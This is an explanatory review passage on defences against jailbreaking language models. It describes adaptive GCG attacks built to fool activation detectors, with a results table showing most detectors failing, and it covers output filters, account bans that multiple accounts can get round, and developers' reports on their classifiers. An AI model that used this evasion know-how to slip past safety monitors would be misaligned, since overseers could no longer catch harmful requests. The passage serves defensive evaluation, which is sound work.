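Developers train a detector on the attacks or harmless prompts they have. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can search for a jailbreak prompt that the detector classifies as normal. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks designed this way defeated most of the published defences they examined.

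Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on MTK and four older detectors. They changed GCG so that its search minimises two things at once:

loss = (1 − λ) × jailbreak loss + λ × evasion loss

The jailbreak loss is low when the model is likely to begin a compliant reply, and the evasion loss is low when the detector registers nothing unusual. The number λ sets the balance between them. HiddenDetect, for example, measures the similarity between a prompt's activations and a refusal direction, so the evasion loss against it is that similarity.

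| Detector | Ordinary GCG caught | Adaptive GCG caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG caught, Vicuna | Adaptive GCG succeeds unnoticed, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% |

The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of prompts the detector misses. For MTK, this is 0.72 × 0.24, or 17%. The calculation assumes the detector catches working and failed jailbreaks equally often, which may not be true.

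HiddenDetect fell from 83% to 4% under attack, a drop that a customer who saw only the first figure would not have known about. MTK lost much less. It looks at every layer, so an attacker can't hide the signal by changing only one. Its ranks also change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimise against, so the attack had to use a smoother approximation. Somebody may find a better approximation, and MTK's designers also designed the attack on it.

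The test gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, which an ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have. But Llama 2 and Vicuna are old chat models without extended reasoning, so the results don't show whether MTK would detect forged reasoning or a long puzzle.

### Filters on the answer

An output filter can catch an attack however the request is phrased, if the answer is plainly harmful. It is therefore a natural defence against forged reasoning, puzzles, mathematical rewrites and prefills. It is weaker against answers written in cipher, and it misses most overthinking attacks because their answers are usually harmless.

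A filter that waits for the full answer delays it, while one that checks the answer as it is written may stop the model only after an attacker has seen something useful. Either filter is too late if an agent has already sent an email or run a program. If users can read the model's reasoning, the filter has to check that as well.

There is little direct evidence on how much output filters help against attacks on reasoning. Tests on closed models usually measure the model and its filters together, and tests on open-weight models often run without any filter.

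### Action against accounts

Many of the strongest attacks need several attempts, which gives a company the chance to notice a pattern and restrict the account. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 20% chance of triggering a ban. The chance of a success before the ban is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20) = 9%

Without bans, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. With bans, an attacker with ten accounts would still succeed about 61% of the time, so bans work well only if new accounts are hard to get.

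OpenAI says it treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively and has improved how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra handle context across conversations. These measures could expose an attacker who starts a new conversation for every attempt, as AutoRAN does. Account checks are much less useful against text planted in a web page, because the requests come from the victim's account. They also miss an attack that works the first time and triggers no filter.

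Anthropic uses access rules in another way, offering the same model as two products, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

### What developers report

OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, later analysis of suspicious activity, and action against misuse. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse, so such detectors are now used outside research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

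That is a big improvement, but it comes mainly from new training rather than from filters around the model. The tests are OpenAI's own and cover one subject. OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer tasks, and that internal and external testers looked for jailbreaks so the company could fix them.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for Claude Fable. When they flag a request to Fable 5, Anthropic has the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityBrief UK reports that the classifiers may block a harmless prompt if they can't clearly establish that it is safe. Blocking such prompts makes the safeguard harder to get around, but it also somewhat hinders people who do legitimate security work.

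Fable 5 also shows how quickly a good test result can become outdated. Anthropic says that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests). A jailbreak technique nevertheless led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of protection against new techniques.

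People also disagree about what counts as breaking these safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 about subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that the hacker's posts didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based partly on how much capability an attacker gains and how broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that testers found no jailbreak of critical severity, and that the safeguards still block some harmless requests.

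### Which safeguards survive an adaptive attacker?

The table sorts the safeguards by the hardest kind of test they have passed. All of them depend on whoever runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can use every type listed, including activation detectors, which customers of a closed model can't run themselves. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out all the safeguards, and no provider can monitor or ban that person's account.

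| Safeguard | Status | Evidence and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| MTK activation detector | Partly held under adaptive testing | Caught 76% and 85% of adaptive attacks, on old models without extended reasoning |
| Claude Fable's classifiers | Partly held under adaptive testing | No universal jailbreak in the bug bounty, but a later technique required a new classifier |
| Ignoring or rejecting prefilled text | Held only against known attacks | Blocks direct prefills, but not other ways to shape the reply |
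| Removing special tokens | Held only against known attacks | Redesigned attacks succeeded without the tokens |
| DeepSeek's filter | Held only against known attacks | Tested on fixed jailbreak templates |
| Real-time reasoning monitor | Held only against known attacks | Finds faulty reasoning, not harmful content |
| Skipping suspicious layers | Held only against known attacks | Test and training jailbreaks came from the same collection |
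| Four older activation detectors | Failed under adaptive testing | Caught 0% to 28% of adaptive attacks |
| Output filters, measured separately | Untested against attacks on reasoning | Cannot undo an agent's earlier actions |
| Account restrictions | Untested in published experiments | Cannot identify an attacker who plants text in a web page |
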